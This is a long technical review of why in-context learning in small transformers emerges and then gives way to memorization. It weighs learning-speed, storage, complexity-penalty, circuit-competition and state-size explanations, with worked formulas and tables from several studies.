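Transience may not need separate circuits. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied in-context linear regression with kernel regression, which combines fixed features and so can't develop circuits. As the training data grew, kernel regression first predicted from the average training task, then came close to ridge regression, and finally approached the memorizing predictor. They show that ridge regression is roughly the memorizing predictor without the terms that depend on the finer statistics of the M training tasks, and that those terms take more data to learn. The order of learning still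 matters in this account, but the network generalizes on the way to memorizing, as part of one process.

They also tested this explanation on 12-layer transformers trained on 256 tasks. When they adjusted the tasks to remove some of these finer statistics, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression throughout training, even though M was unchanged. For regression, then, the number of tasks may matter mainly because a larger sample looks more like the distribution it came from. This argument has no obvious counterpart in Nguyen and Reddy's theory, which concerns single item-label pairs.

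### What the theory implies for size

Suppose a larger network memorizes s times as fast and learns to copy r times as fast. The threshold M*, where memorizing and learning to copy take equal time, then changes by a factor of (s/r)^1.43. If both speeds double, M* stays the same. If a larger MLP memorizes twice as fast but copying develops at the same speed, M* rises by a factor of about 2.7, for example from 10,000 pairs to 27,000.

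This is an inference from the theory. Nguyen and Reddy did not test it, and they kept the MLP at one width in their main runs. The storage view also predicts that larger networks have higher thresholds, so finding this would not distinguish the two views.

In the closest test, Wurgaft and colleagues modelled one of their tasks on this one and found that wider MLPs raise the boundary between memorizing and generalizing. They attribute this to complexity and did not isolate learning speed. Gibson and colleagues changed speed directly in a two-layer transformer. Speeding up memorization raised a similar threshold about tenfold, and slowing the in-context circuit raised it about twofold. So learning speed can move the threshold, but these experiments didn't vary network size.

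There is good evidence that larger networks memorize faster. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, some far more common than others. Larger networks generally needed fewer training steps to memorize a sequence. The networks also memorized faster as training went on, because practice on some sequences made others easier to learn. After training switched to an entirely new set of sequences, the largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of them after seeing them once.

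But memorization sped up according to the same power law in networks of every size. The main difference was that it kept speeding up for longer in the larger ones, so the advantage of size isn't a constant factor such as two. Much of the benefit may therefore come after copying has developed or the chance to learn it has passed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn faster because their attention heads can pass more information about a sequence to the MLP, but this explanation may not apply to the item-label task, where the MLP receives the whole query directly.

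Their results on width also cast doubt on the simple inference. Widening the MLP beyond the embedding dimension lowered the training loss only slightly. In the earlier item-label experiments, the MLP was already about eight times as wide as the input vectors.

A larger network may also learn the general method faster. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measures how fast networks generalize and memorize on division modulo a prime, using random labels to time memorization. Doubling the number of parameters cut the time to generalize by a factor of about 2.2. The time to memorize grew roughly as e^(11.1f), where f is the share of the network's estimated capacity that the dataset takes up. By this formula, doubling a network's size makes it memorize about nine times as fast if the dataset took up 40% of its original capacity, but only about a third faster if the dataset took up 5%.

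By the rough count above, 10,000 labels fill about 5% of the MLP in the item-label experiment. If the formula applied there and copying kept its speed, doubling the MLP would multiply M* by about 1.5 instead of 2.7. If copying sped up as much as modular division did, M* would fall. These results are only illustrations, because they apply the formula to a different task and network, but they show that whether M* rises or falls depends on whether memorization or copying speeds up more with size.

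The theory also describes only one layer and assumes many more pairs than items in the prompt. Its separation of memorizing from copying is specific to this task, since one-layer networks in the random-sequence experiments couldn't memorize at all with their attention switched off. Nguyen and Reddy say that capacity may matter in other settings.

### A solvable model without a race

A model from November 2026 has a similar transition but no competing circuits. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, studied a single layer of linear attention with no MLP, trained on noise-free linear regression. Every training prompt has its own task, so M is the number of prompts as well as tasks. The network's output is linear in its weights, so they could solve the training equations exactly. The weights approach their final values exponentially along independent directions,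 each at a rate that depends on the training data.

With 10-dimensional inputs and prompts of 100 examples, training on 10 tasks brought the training loss close to zero while the loss on new tasks rose. With 100 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell throughout training. Bai and Huang found the same change from memorizing to generalizing in the losses that remain after unlimited training. At that point it no longer matters how fast the network learned each direction, so the result in this model doesn't depend on which solution comes first.

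It depends on the number of tasks relative to the number of weights. In the simplest version, the network has D² weights for D-dimensional inputs. With fewer than D² training prompts, the weights can fit every training answer exactly and some directions remain undetermined. The transition comes at a somewhat larger number. (Lu and colleagues put it at only D tasks in a similar network, but there each task could appear in many prompts.)

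This resembles the storage view more than the speed view, but this network, like the linear attention discussed earlier, can't store a list of tasks. It memorizes only in the sense of overfitting its training prompts. The full model has D(D + 1) trainable weights, and that number can increase only if the inputs have more dimensions. Larger networks needed more tasks before they generalized well, but they also had a harder regression problem to solve, so the result doesn't show what happens when a network grows and its task stays the same.

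## The complexity view: larger models accept more complicated solutions

A network that ends training as a memorizer must have had room for all M tasks, so limited storage can't explain why it generalized first. In June 2025, Wurgaft and colleagues explained this order as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better but is more complicated, because it contains a list of tasks. Early in training there is little evidence in its favour, so the network behaves like the simpler generalizing predictor. Later the evidence outweighs the extra complexity, and the network shifts to memorizing. On this account, larger networks memorize more because they are less biased toward simple solutions.

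The theory treats a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. In the urn example, the predictors gave probabilities of 0.73 and 0.80 for another red ball, so a network that weights them equally gives about 0.77. Training shifts the weights, and the theory is a formula for how they shift.

### Deriving the formula

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The odds between two hypotheses after seeing data are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the data. Here the hypotheses are the two predictors and the data are the training sequences. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds in favour of the memorizing predictor are its advantage in fit minus a penalty for its complexity.

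Let ΔL(M) be the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. An ideal learner would add ΔL(M) to the log-odds with every sequence. Real networks learn less efficiently, and Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss at step u exceeds its final value by about A/u^α, where A and α are constants and α lies between 0 and 1. Adding this up over t steps gives roughly A t^(1−α)/(1 − α), so they take the effective number of sequences to be γt^(1−α), with γ absorbing the other constants. If α is 0.5, four times as much training provides only twice as much evidence. (The step is a loose one. In the derivation, γ also depends on a predictor's own loss, which can change with M, but they fit it as a single constant.)

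The penalty depends on Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a predictor. A standard way to favour simple hypotheses is to make the prior probability proportional to 2^(−K), so that each extra bit halves it. Wurgaft and colleagues use K^β instead of K, and a β below 1 makes the preference milder. The log-odds, η, are then

η(t, M) = γ t^(1−α) ΔL(M) − C(M)

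C(M) = ln 2 × [K_mem(M)^β − K_gen^β]

where K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The memorizing predictor's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the generalizing predictor gets the rest. When η is −2 the memorizing weight is 12%, and when η is 2 it is 88%.

Only the first term changes during training. If the memorizing predictor is the more complicated of the two, η starts below zero and rises. Transience occurs when it crosses zero, which happens at

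t*(M) = [C(M) / (γ ΔL(M))]^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks delays this moment because the list gets longer, which raises C(M), and because the two predictors become more alike, which shrinks ΔL(M). If α and β were both 0.5 and the loss gap stayed fixed, t* would be roughly proportional to M for long lists, but the shrinking gap makes it grow faster. As the gap approaches zero, t* grows without limit, and the network keeps generalizing however long it is trained. The task diversity threshold M* is the number of tasks at which t* exceeds the length of the training run.

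### Measuring complexity with file compression

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compressing files. For each predictor, they took a short Python program that implements it and any data it needs, such as the table of all M urns. They removed comments and extra spaces, stored each table as differences between successive numbers, ran four standard compressors and kept the smallest result. They left out the PyTorch library because both programs call it. The generalizing program needs no table of tasks, so only K_mem grows with M.

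### How well the formula fits

The experiments covered urns, linear regression and a noisy version of Nguyen and Reddy's item-label task. The transformers were small, with an embedding width of 64 and one attention head per layer. For each set-up, Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, usually for 100,000 steps. They then mapped how close each network was to the two predictors at each point in training. Varying the context length, the number of dimensions and the MLP width gave 72 maps. They fitted α, β and γ separately for each map on 80% of its points and kept the rest for testing.

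The formula closely reproduced the networks' predictions. It explained 97% of the variance on average in linear regression, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn task, while mean agreement in classification was 0.92. It uses only three constants per map, whereas an earlier method that fitted a separate weight at every point would need over 900 numbers for many of the maps. Both exponents are necessary, because the formula penalizes complexity far too heavily without β and predicts memorization far too early without α.

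These figures are a weaker test of the theory than they look. The held-out points lie among the fitted ones on the same smooth map, so predicting them is mostly interpolation. Each map also has its own constants, so we can't use a good fit at one width to predict what will happen at another.

The formula's predictions about timing are less accurate, so it evidently misses something about how these networks train. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on 256 tasks for 2 million steps and on 512 tasks for 10 million, with a gradually falling learning rate. The time to transience did grow faster than the number of tasks, but the last two switches they observed deviated from the formula, as progress towards memorizing slowed. With a constant learning rate, networks often levelled off before they reached the memorizing predictor, although the formula gives it a weight that approaches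 1. Lowering the learning rate during training helped in some runs, but in linear regression, lengthening the initial warm-up from 500 to 5,000 steps undid the benefit.

### Wider MLPs and a lower penalty

To study size, Wurgaft and colleagues kept the embedding width at 64 and varied the MLP width, using 32, 256 and 512 hidden units in their main design. After the same amount of training, wider networks still memorized at task counts where narrower ones generalized. The formula fitted the results at each width, and the fitted β fell exponentially as the MLP grew wider. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models may penalize complexity less.

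Invented numbers illustrate how much a small change in β can matter. Suppose the memorizing predictor takes 10,000 bits, the generalizing predictor takes 100 bits, α is 0.5, and γΔL is 0.1.

| β | 10,000^β | 100^β | Difference | Time to transience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 389,000 steps |
| 0.4 | 39.8 | 6.3 | 33.5 | 54,000 steps |

Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the penalty by a factor of 2.7. The time to transience scales as the penalty raised to the power 1/(1 − α), which is 2 here, so it falls about sevenfold. In a run of 100,000 steps, the network with β at 0.4 would have switched to memorizing about halfway through, while the one with β at 0.5 would still be generalizing at the end. With β at 1, the switch would take 4.7 billion steps.

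The exponential decline can't safely be extended to much larger networks. If it continued, β would approach zero, both powers would approach 1, and the complexity penalty would disappear. A wide enough network would then memorize from the start, however many tasks it was trained on. An MLP with 512 hidden units is also tiny by the standards of language models, and the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of adding layers or widening the embedding.

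### Could speed or storage produce the same result?

The more serious problem is that β is fitted to the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If wider networks memorize more, for whatever reason, at least one of the three constants has to change to fit the data. A falling β summarizes that shift, but showing that a weaker preference for simplicity causes it would require measuring the preference separately or predicting β for a new width before training.

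Learning speed is an alternative explanation. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, a wider MLP that memorizes faster would raise the boundary even if the preference for simplicity stayed the same.

It might seem that faster learning should raise γ and leave β alone. In the example above, raising γ by a factor of 2.7 would also shorten the time to transience about sevenfold. Across different numbers of tasks, however, the two changes have different effects:

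| Memorizing predictor's complexity | Speed-up from lowering β to 0.4 | Speed-up from raising γ 2.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 5.1 times | 7.2 times |
| 10,000 bits | 7.2 times | 7.2 times |
| 100,000 bits | 10.7 times | 7.2 times |

So the maps contain some information that could separate β from γ, and the fits favoured a change in β. But faster memorization need not speed everything up equally. According to the formula in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, extra size speeds up memorization most when the data take up much of a network's capacity. If that holds here, extra width helps most with long lists of tasks, just as a lower β does.

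One way to tell them apart would be to keep the width fixed and speed up only the MLP's learning. If the fitted β fell, then β would at least partly measure speed. Gibson and colleagues changed learning speed directly, but they didn't fit this formula to the result.

Storage could also explain the change, because the formula calculates ΔL from ideal predictors and so uses the same loss gap at every width. A narrow network may only approximate the memorizing predictor. Gibson and colleagues, who study Markov chains, point out that when there are many tasks, architectural limits could even give the generalizing predictor a lower loss on the training data than the memorizing one. If a wider MLP stores the tasks more accurately, the real loss gap grows, and the fit can account for this only by changing its constants.

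A rough count suggests that storage limits might matter in part of the urn experiment. The networks had one layer, with about 20,000, 49,000 and 82,000 parameters at the three MLP widths. An urn with eight colours has seven free proportions, so it takes 56 bits to store at 8 bits per proportion. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the three networks could hold about 290, 700 and 1,170 urns; at 2 bits, they could hold about 730, 1,760 and 2,930. The experiment went up to 4,096 urns, more than any of these estimates. But the middle network has room for 256 urns at either rate, so a lack of room probably doesn't explain its long generalizing phase with 256 urns.

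### What a transformer finds complicated

Compressed length may also be a poor guide to what is hard for a transformer to learn. In three classification maps with 16-dimensional items, the memorizing and generalizing programs compressed to about the same size when there were few items, and their losses were also close. The formula therefore did not strongly favor memorizing, but the networks memorized anyway. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five for these three maps, which mostly corrected the fit. Copying a label from the prompt was apparently harder for the network than the code length suggested. They call the assumed link between program length and difficulty for a transformer a crucial limitation.

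The arrangement of the tasks also matters, so compressed length alone can't determine when a network starts to memorize. In Turnbull and Simon's experiment with 256 regression tasks, removing the tasks' fourth-order statistics, which reflect how often extreme values occur, kept the transformer generalizing. Scaling these statistics down to 0.3 of their usual size delayed memorization. The compressed length should have been similar in every case, because a memorizing network always had to store 256 vectors of eight coordinates. Small differences between the ideal memorizing predictors didn't explain the delay either.

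Another approach is to measure complexity inside the trained network. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used the local learning coefficient, λ, which they estimate by nudging the weights around a solution and recording how much the loss rises. It works roughly as a count of the parameters that the solution really depends on. In Bayesian statistics, the log-odds for the memorizing solution after s samples are then approximately

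s ΔL − Δλ ln s

where Δλ is how much more complex the memorizing solution is. The complexity term grows here, whereas it is constant in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, but s eventually outgrows ln s, so the better fit still wins in the end. This result concerns Bayesian inference, and Carroll and colleagues use it only as a qualitative guide to ordinary training.

Carroll and colleagues' measurements support part of the account. As tasks were added, the loss gap shrank and the complexity of the memorizing networks rose, passing that of ridge regression around the point where transience first appeared. But measured complexity stopped rising above 32 tasks, well before the transition. Networks still memorized up to 128 tasks and settled near ridge regression from 362 upwards. The researchers suspect that the networks had learned only an incomplete version of the memorizing predictor. If the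 plateau is real, the shrinking loss gap must be the main cause of the transition near the threshold.

Carroll and colleagues also compared four two-layer networks, with embedding and MLP widths both set to 128, 256 or 512 (two networks shared the smallest width but had different numbers of attention heads). The threshold rose slightly with size. The MLP-width experiment showed a change in the same direction, but this comparison doesn't show which of the two widths was responsible. Storage seems an unlikely cause, since 256 tasks at 64 bits each take about 16,000 bits, and the largest network, with 2.65 million parameters, could hold over 2 million bits even at 0.8 bits per parameter. They leave open the possibility, though, that limited capacity plays some part.

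Wurgaft and colleagues' formula also requires the two weights to add up to 1, so a network that memorizes more must generalize less. This restriction matters for model size because a network with separate circuits for the two strategies might be able to keep both, and Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that widening the embedding made in-context learning last longer.

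## The competition view: wider networks can hold both strategies

All the circuits in a transformer read from and write to the same residual stream. According to the competition view, the circuits that recall stored answers and the circuits that use the prompt interfere with each other in this shared stream. In-context learning (ICL) appears first, then fades as stored answers displace it. A wider network has more room for both, so it should keep ICL for longer. The storage and complexity views instead predict that larger networks will rely more on memorization.

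"Room" here means having enough separate directions to limit interference between circuits, rather than enough weights to store more facts. A space with d coordinates has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents 1,600 characters in 64 coordinates must use overlapping directions, so one circuit's output can disturb what another reads. The cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.125 for a width of 64 and about 0.06 for a width of 256. Widening the network should reduce this interference even if the network has no more to store.

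### Training a hundred times longer

Singh and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2023, after training transformers on the Omniglot task about a hundred times longer than Chan and colleagues had. Their standard network had 12 layers and a width of 64, and learned 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each. Most runs lasted 50 million steps, with 32 prompts per step and two random starts for each experiment.

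Chan and colleagues had stopped training at 500,000 steps, before ICL peaked in this setting. They did see ICL fade when some training prompts contained no drawing of the queried character, but the network had to memorize to answer those prompts because there was nothing to copy. In the 2023 experiments, every training prompt contained the answer, so copying would have kept working, but the network still switched to stored information.

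The decline also occurs with data other than handwriting. Singh and colleagues replaced the images with word vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models, and sorted them into 3,200 groups of five. ICL didn't always appear with these inputs, but whenever it did, it later faded. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reproduces the decline in another small classification task.

### Depth, width and two controls

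Adding layers had no consistent effect. An 18-layer network peaked lower than the 12-layer one, and ICL declined at a similar rate at every depth. This fits the competition view, because extra layers don't widen the residual stream.

Widening the embedding raised the ICL peak and made the later decline more gradual. Wider networks also scored higher on the in-weights learning (IWL) test, so the gain in ICL didn't come at the expense of stored answers. But ICL still declined in these networks, and the experiments don't show that any width would prevent that.

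Singh and colleagues attribute the longer persistence of ICL in wider networks to weaker competition between the two strategies. To check whether wider networks were simply better at ICL, they trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve. In one set of runs, labels changed from prompt to prompt, so only ICL worked. In the other, the prompt never contained the queried character, so only IWL worked. Width consistently improved IWL but not ICL. If the two strategies developed independently, better IWL should, if anything, have made wider networks rely less on ICL, but ICL lasted longer.

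Their second line of evidence comes from weight decay. A moderate penalty on all the weights stopped ICL from declining for as long as they trained, and IWL began to fade instead. Too strong a penalty brought the ICL decline back. They then penalized one part of the network at a time. ICL lasted longer when they penalized the MLP blocks or the image encoder, the network that turns each drawing into a vector, but it still faded when they penalized only attention. Since MLP blocks are thought to hold much of the stored information, they concluded that limiting storage protects ICL.

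This result is weaker evidence for competition than the result on width. A penalty on the MLP blocks can slow memorization as well as free up shared capacity, so the speed view predicts much the same thing. The penalty preserved ICL, but the networks that kept it had little or no IWL. However, ICL faded even without weight decay, so the unequal regularization that causes transience in Nguyen and Reddy's model can't be the cause here.

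### More characters, and rarer ones

Singh and colleagues also raised the number of characters from 1,600 to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the originals. ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly. They then compared two datasets of 256,000 images, one with 12,800 characters and 20 images of each, the other with 1,600 characters and 160 images of each. The dataset with more characters favoured ICL much more. They suggest this is because each character occurs less often in training.

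ICL faded more slowly when there were more characters, which suggests that the time it takes to memorize their associations matters too. If lack of capacity were the only cause, more characters should have made ICL fade faster, because the network would have had more associations to store.

The frequency of each character has a similar effect. In natural language, a few words are very common and most are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Singh and colleagues imitated it by making the probability of the character ranked r proportional to 1/r^α. With 1,600 characters, the shares work out as follows:

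| α | Commonest character | Ten commonest together | Effect on ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 0.6% | Peaks, then declines |
| 1 | 13% | 37% | Peaks much later, then declines slowly |
| 2 | 61% | 94% | Never appears |

When α is 1, most characters are rarer than they would be if all were equally frequent, so memorizing them takes longer. When α is 2, a network can answer nearly every query by memorizing ten characters, so learning to copy would help little. Stopping training early with α at 1 left a network with some of both abilities, but this only postponed the decline in ICL.

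### What replaces in-context learning

In 2025, Singh and colleagues looked for the competition in a smaller network with two attention layers, no MLP blocks and a width of 64. It learned 12,800 characters from prompts with two labelled images and a query. ICL again rose and fell, but this time the hybrid strategy mentioned earlier replaced it. This strategy, which they call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), uses stored associations to choose among the labels in the prompt. When the right label was in the prompt but attached to the wrong image, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. Accuracy was 0.08% if the right label was not in the prompt.

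Both strategies use the second layer in nearly the same way. Suppose the prompt shows character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25, and the query is another drawing of X. In ICL, a first-layer head attends from each label to the image before it and adds information about that image to the label's position. A second-layer head matches the query to the information about X at label 24's position and copies the label. In CIWL, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself, so its position carries information only about label 24. The second-layer head has learned to associate drawings of X with label 24, so it finds the label directly and copies it.

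Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining layers from different points in training. When they put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, ICL rose and fell almost exactly as before. When they instead fixed the first layer as it was at one point in training, the network's behaviour hardly changed after that point. So the switch happens in the first layer, and both strategies use the second layer.

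The two strategies may compete for attention within a head. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a first-layer head that attends fully to the label can't also attend to the image before it. Extra width doesn't remove that constraint, though extra heads might. But the competition doesn't seem to come simply from a shortage of heads. Singh and colleagues found three first-layer heads that ICL depended on and retrained the network with them switched off throughout. ICL still appeared, though slightly later, and faded a little more slowly.

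The second layer, where eight heads of eight dimensions each must hold 12,800 associations, also shows signs of crowding. Sharpening one head's attention improved its accuracy when it worked alone, but often made the network worse when all the heads were active. Singh and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the heads store overlapping associations and depend on one another.

### How the rival strategy helps

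The shared second layer also helps explain why ICL appears at all. Singh and colleagues trained the same kind of network on data that only ICL could solve, and its training stalled on a long plateau. When they gave it a fixed second layer from a network that had finished training on ordinary prompts, it learned ICL quickly. ICL was thus easier to learn when the network could also use CIWL.

That second layer came from a network that had gone through an ICL phase, so ICL might have shaped it. So they repeated the test with second layers from a network trained only on data that CIWL could solve. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still made ICL possible. Earlier layers had not developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialized. Once CIWL had fully formed, switching the network to ordinary prompts no longer produced ICL.

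Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". Stored answers can help ICL as well as harm it, since CIWL first helps build a part that ICL needs and later takes over the first layer. CIWL can develop without ICL's help. It developed almost as usual when the researchers blocked ICL by preventing first-layer heads from attending to the previous position.

They summarize the process in a small mathematical model with four vectors, a, b, c and d. ICL needs a, b and c, while CIWL needs d, b and c. (Singh (2025), in *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, likewise describes the strategies as sharing two of three sub-circuits.) Training minimizes

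(E_ICL + μ) × E_CIWL + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

Each E measures how far the product of a strategy's three vectors is from its target. The errors multiply, so either strategy can reduce the loss. The constant μ makes ICL slightly worse in the long run. The constant α (unrelated to the Zipf exponent above) sets the strength of competition by penalizing the network for keeping both a and d. In the simulation, d has 160 coordinates and the other vectors have 20 each, so CIWL takes longer to learn. With μ and α both at 0.1, ICL appears first and then fades.

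In the model, width might affect ICL through α. Once CIWL is nearly perfect, E_CIWL is close to zero, and almost the only term still changing a is the last one, which shrinks it at a rate of about 2α‖d‖². Halving α would roughly double the time ICL takes to fade, and with α at zero nothing would remove it. If a wider network has a lower α, the model reproduces the gentler declines reported in 2023. The link between width and α is an inference, because Singh and colleagues chose α by hand in 2025 and did not study width.

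They did test the prediction that ICL persists when μ is zero, because it is then as good as CIWL in the long run and develops first. They had suspected that ICL is slightly worse on Omniglot because it must match two different drawings of the same character, while CIWL only has to find a label that never varies. So they made the matching image in the prompt identical to the query. ICL then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. Limited room therefore makes ICL fade only if CIWL also fits the training data better.

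However, ICL that persists for this reason may be quite narrow. *Training In-Context and In-Weights Mixtures Via Contrastive Context Sampling* studied fine-tuning language models with examples in the prompt and found that ICL degenerates into copying labels when all the examples resemble the query. With randomly chosen examples, the models lost ICL and relied on their weights.

### Giving each strategy its own space

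If the strategies conflict because they share a representation, giving each its own should preserve both. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a network called CoQE. An image encoder turns the query into a vector without using the rest of the prompt. A transformer processes the labelled examples and produces a vector for each label they contain. Each other label uses a vector stored in the weights. The network scores each label by the inner product of its vector with the query's.

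They trained CoQE and ordinary transformers for 100,000 steps on five versions of the Omniglot task, which differed in character frequencies and in the share of prompts that contained a match. The table gives average accuracy on the two tests (chance is 50% for ICL).

| Network | Parameters | ICL | IWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 12 layers, small image encoder | 0.9 million | 64.4% | 47.3% |
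| Ordinary transformer, 4 layers, larger image encoder | 1.0 million | 50.3% | 71.3% |
| CoQE, 4 layers, larger image encoder | 1.0 million | 88.7% | 79.2% |

CoQE kept both abilities when Chen and colleagues combined its separate spaces with random noise, which they added to the label scores during training and increased over time. Without the noise, ICL appeared and then fell to 55.1%, while IWL reached 99.6%. With their preferred amount of noise, ICL scored 91.2% and IWL scored 89.3%. Noise didn't help an ordinary transformer, so CoQE seems to need both the separate spaces and the noise.

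The design does more than separate the two kinds of information. A label vector computed from the prompt always replaces the stored one, so the network never has to learn which source to prefer. An extra term in the training loss ensures that the stored vectors are also good. CoQE's success shows that one network can hold both strategies, but the noise-free result is evidence against the idea that sharing a space is the only reason they conflict.

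Chen and colleagues got a better result without noise when they fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on arithmetic problems and prevented the question from attending to the conditions before it. The model kept more ICL than under ordinary fine-tuning, but training lasted only 300 steps, which may have been too short for ICL to fade.

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2025) pursued the same goal in *Dual Process Learning* through "weight forgetting", which erases some learned weights during training. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this method in their Omniglot comparison and found that ICL stayed at chance, though they note that the method was meant for a different kind of input.

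### More room or different speeds?

Chen and colleagues' results on size seem to contradict the 2023 finding. In one comparison, they increased a setting labelled H, apparently the transformer's width, from 64 to 72, and ICL accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. But their training stopped at 100,000 steps, whereas ICL in the 2023 experiments peaked only after 500,000, so the larger network may not have acquired ICL yet. An unlucky random start could also explain such a large drop after such a small change.

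The pattern was clearer when they enlarged only the image encoder and kept the transformer's width at 64. IWL improved, and ICL fell to chance. They suggest that a network does not use the prompt when the query's vector alone contains enough information to answer. The speed view offers a similar explanation, since clearer image vectors should make characters easier to memorize.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found more memorization when they widened only the MLP. Both results are consistent with the competition view, because these changes give stored answers an advantage without widening the residual stream. But this does not explain why widening the residual stream helps.

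The 2025 results make the 2023 control on width less decisive. Singh and colleagues inferred that competition is weaker in wider networks because width didn't consistently help networks trained only on ICL. But in ordinary training, the developing rival strategy helps ICL, and training on data that only ICL can solve removes that help. A wider network that is better at IWL might also build the shared parts sooner, which could raise the ICL peak even if competition didn't weaken.

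Width can also affect learning speed directly. The 2023 experiments used one learning-rate schedule unless stated otherwise, and under the same schedule a wide network's outputs can change faster than a narrow one's. If Nguyen and Reddy's account is right, width could then favour ICL by speeding it up more than it speeds up memorization. The single-strategy runs show no sign of this, but for the reason above they don't rule it out.

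A direct test would measure how fast each strategy develops at each width, adjust the learning rates to equalize the speeds, and then train on data that allow both strategies. Such adjustments are possible, since Gibson and colleagues have already slowed individual circuits in a network of fixed size. If wider networks still kept ICL for longer, having room for both strategies would be the better explanation. Even then, the extra width might help for another reason, because a wider transformer also carries more numbers forward from every position in the prompt and so has more information to learn from.

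## The working-memory view: state size limits general-purpose in-context learning

The fifth view concerns a network's state, the numbers it carries forward from the prompt to its next prediction. Because its weights are fixed, a network that learns a new task from its prompt has to store what it learns in its state. In 2022, Kirsch and colleagues argued that state size limits in-context learning and is a better predictor than parameter count of how well a network learns from its prompt.

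Ordinary training suggests how much state in-context learning might need. One of the baselines was a classifier with no hidden layer, trained on the examples by gradient descent. With ten classes and 784 pixels per image, it has 7,840 weights, which hold everything it has learned. A network that ran the same method inside its state would need to store about as many numbers there.

### Counting the state

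A recurrent network reads the prompt one item at a time and updates a hidden vector after each. That vector holds all the information the network can use from earlier items, so the network's state size is roughly the vector's length, H.

A transformer keeps separate vectors for every earlier position in every layer: a key, which attention uses to find matches, and a value, which it retrieves when it finds one. Its state therefore grows in proportion to

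key size × layers × sequence length

This formula leaves out constant factors, such as the values stored beside the keys. With a key size of 256 across all heads, 12 layers and 100 tokens, it gives a state size of 307,200 numbers.

A recurrent network with a state that wide would need far more parameters than the transformer. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard recurrent design before transformers, has four recurrent weight matrices, each connecting all H values in the hidden state to one another. That makes 4H² weights, or about 3.8 × 10¹¹ when H is 307,200. The transformer has about 9.4 million parameters in its layers, roughly 40,000 times fewer.

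### The comparison across architectures

Kirsch and colleagues trained several architectures with various state sizes on the transformed and relabelled digits described earlier. Besides transformers and LSTMs, they used designs that get a large state from few weights. One was an LSTM whose state is a matrix, built up from products of two vectors. Another was a grid of small LSTMs that share their weights. Enlarging one version of the grid from a single LSTM to 24 × 24 raises the state from 64 numbers to 36,864 without adding to the shared weights.

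Architectures with the same state size learned about equally well from the prompt, even when their parameter counts were very different. Performance tracked state size more closely than parameter count.

They also compared accuracy on the hundredth image after 99 labelled examples. The networks had trained only on tasks made from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Random guessing would be 10% accurate.

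| Tasks made from | Transformer | LSTM | Grid of LSTMs | Gradient descent on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 73.7% | 25.4% | 79.0% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 28.1% | 68.5% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 18.1% | 54.7% | 37.9% |
| Ten random inputs with random labels | 100% | 58.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 19.4% | 12.1% | 24.1% | 14.8% |

The LSTM trained on 2²⁵ (about 34 million) tasks, so it could hardly have memorized them. Its hidden vector had 256 numbers, while the formula gives a state of 102,400 numbers for a transformer with the paper's default settings. Parameter count doesn't explain the gap, because by a rough count the LSTM has about 3.4 million parameters and the transformer has 3.9 million.

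### Was it really the state?

Kirsch and colleagues gave the LSTM a hidden state of only 256 numbers because they found larger LSTMs harder to optimize. Its poor score could therefore reflect a small state, difficult training, or both. The random-label tasks suggest that the small state is not the only cause. Each task has only ten inputs, which recur throughout the prompt, and their labels amount to about 33 bits. The LSTM must also tell the inputs apart, but it has about 25 numbers per input and still got four in ten wrong.

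Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, examined the training problem in over 3,000 runs. Their main task was associative recall, which has become the usual test of working memory. The model reads a list of symbol pairs and then, given several of the symbols, must produce their partners. The pairs change from prompt to prompt, so the weights can't contain the answers.

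Two-layer transformers solved this task over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba, a type of recurrent network called a state-space model, scored near zero at most learning rates and almost perfectly at a few. An earlier comparison tested learning rates that were too far apart and could have missed those few. With a well-chosen rate, Mamba solved the task even on sequences much longer than its width, so some of the apparent limits of recurrent networks were due to poor training.

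Okpekpe and Orvieto also found that a large state isn't enough without the right circuit. A transformer with one attention layer keeps a key and a value for every symbol, but it failed at associative recall however wide they made it. Each position holds information only about its own symbol, so attention can find the earlier copy of a symbol but not the partner that followed it. When they added a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring positions, the single layer solved the task.

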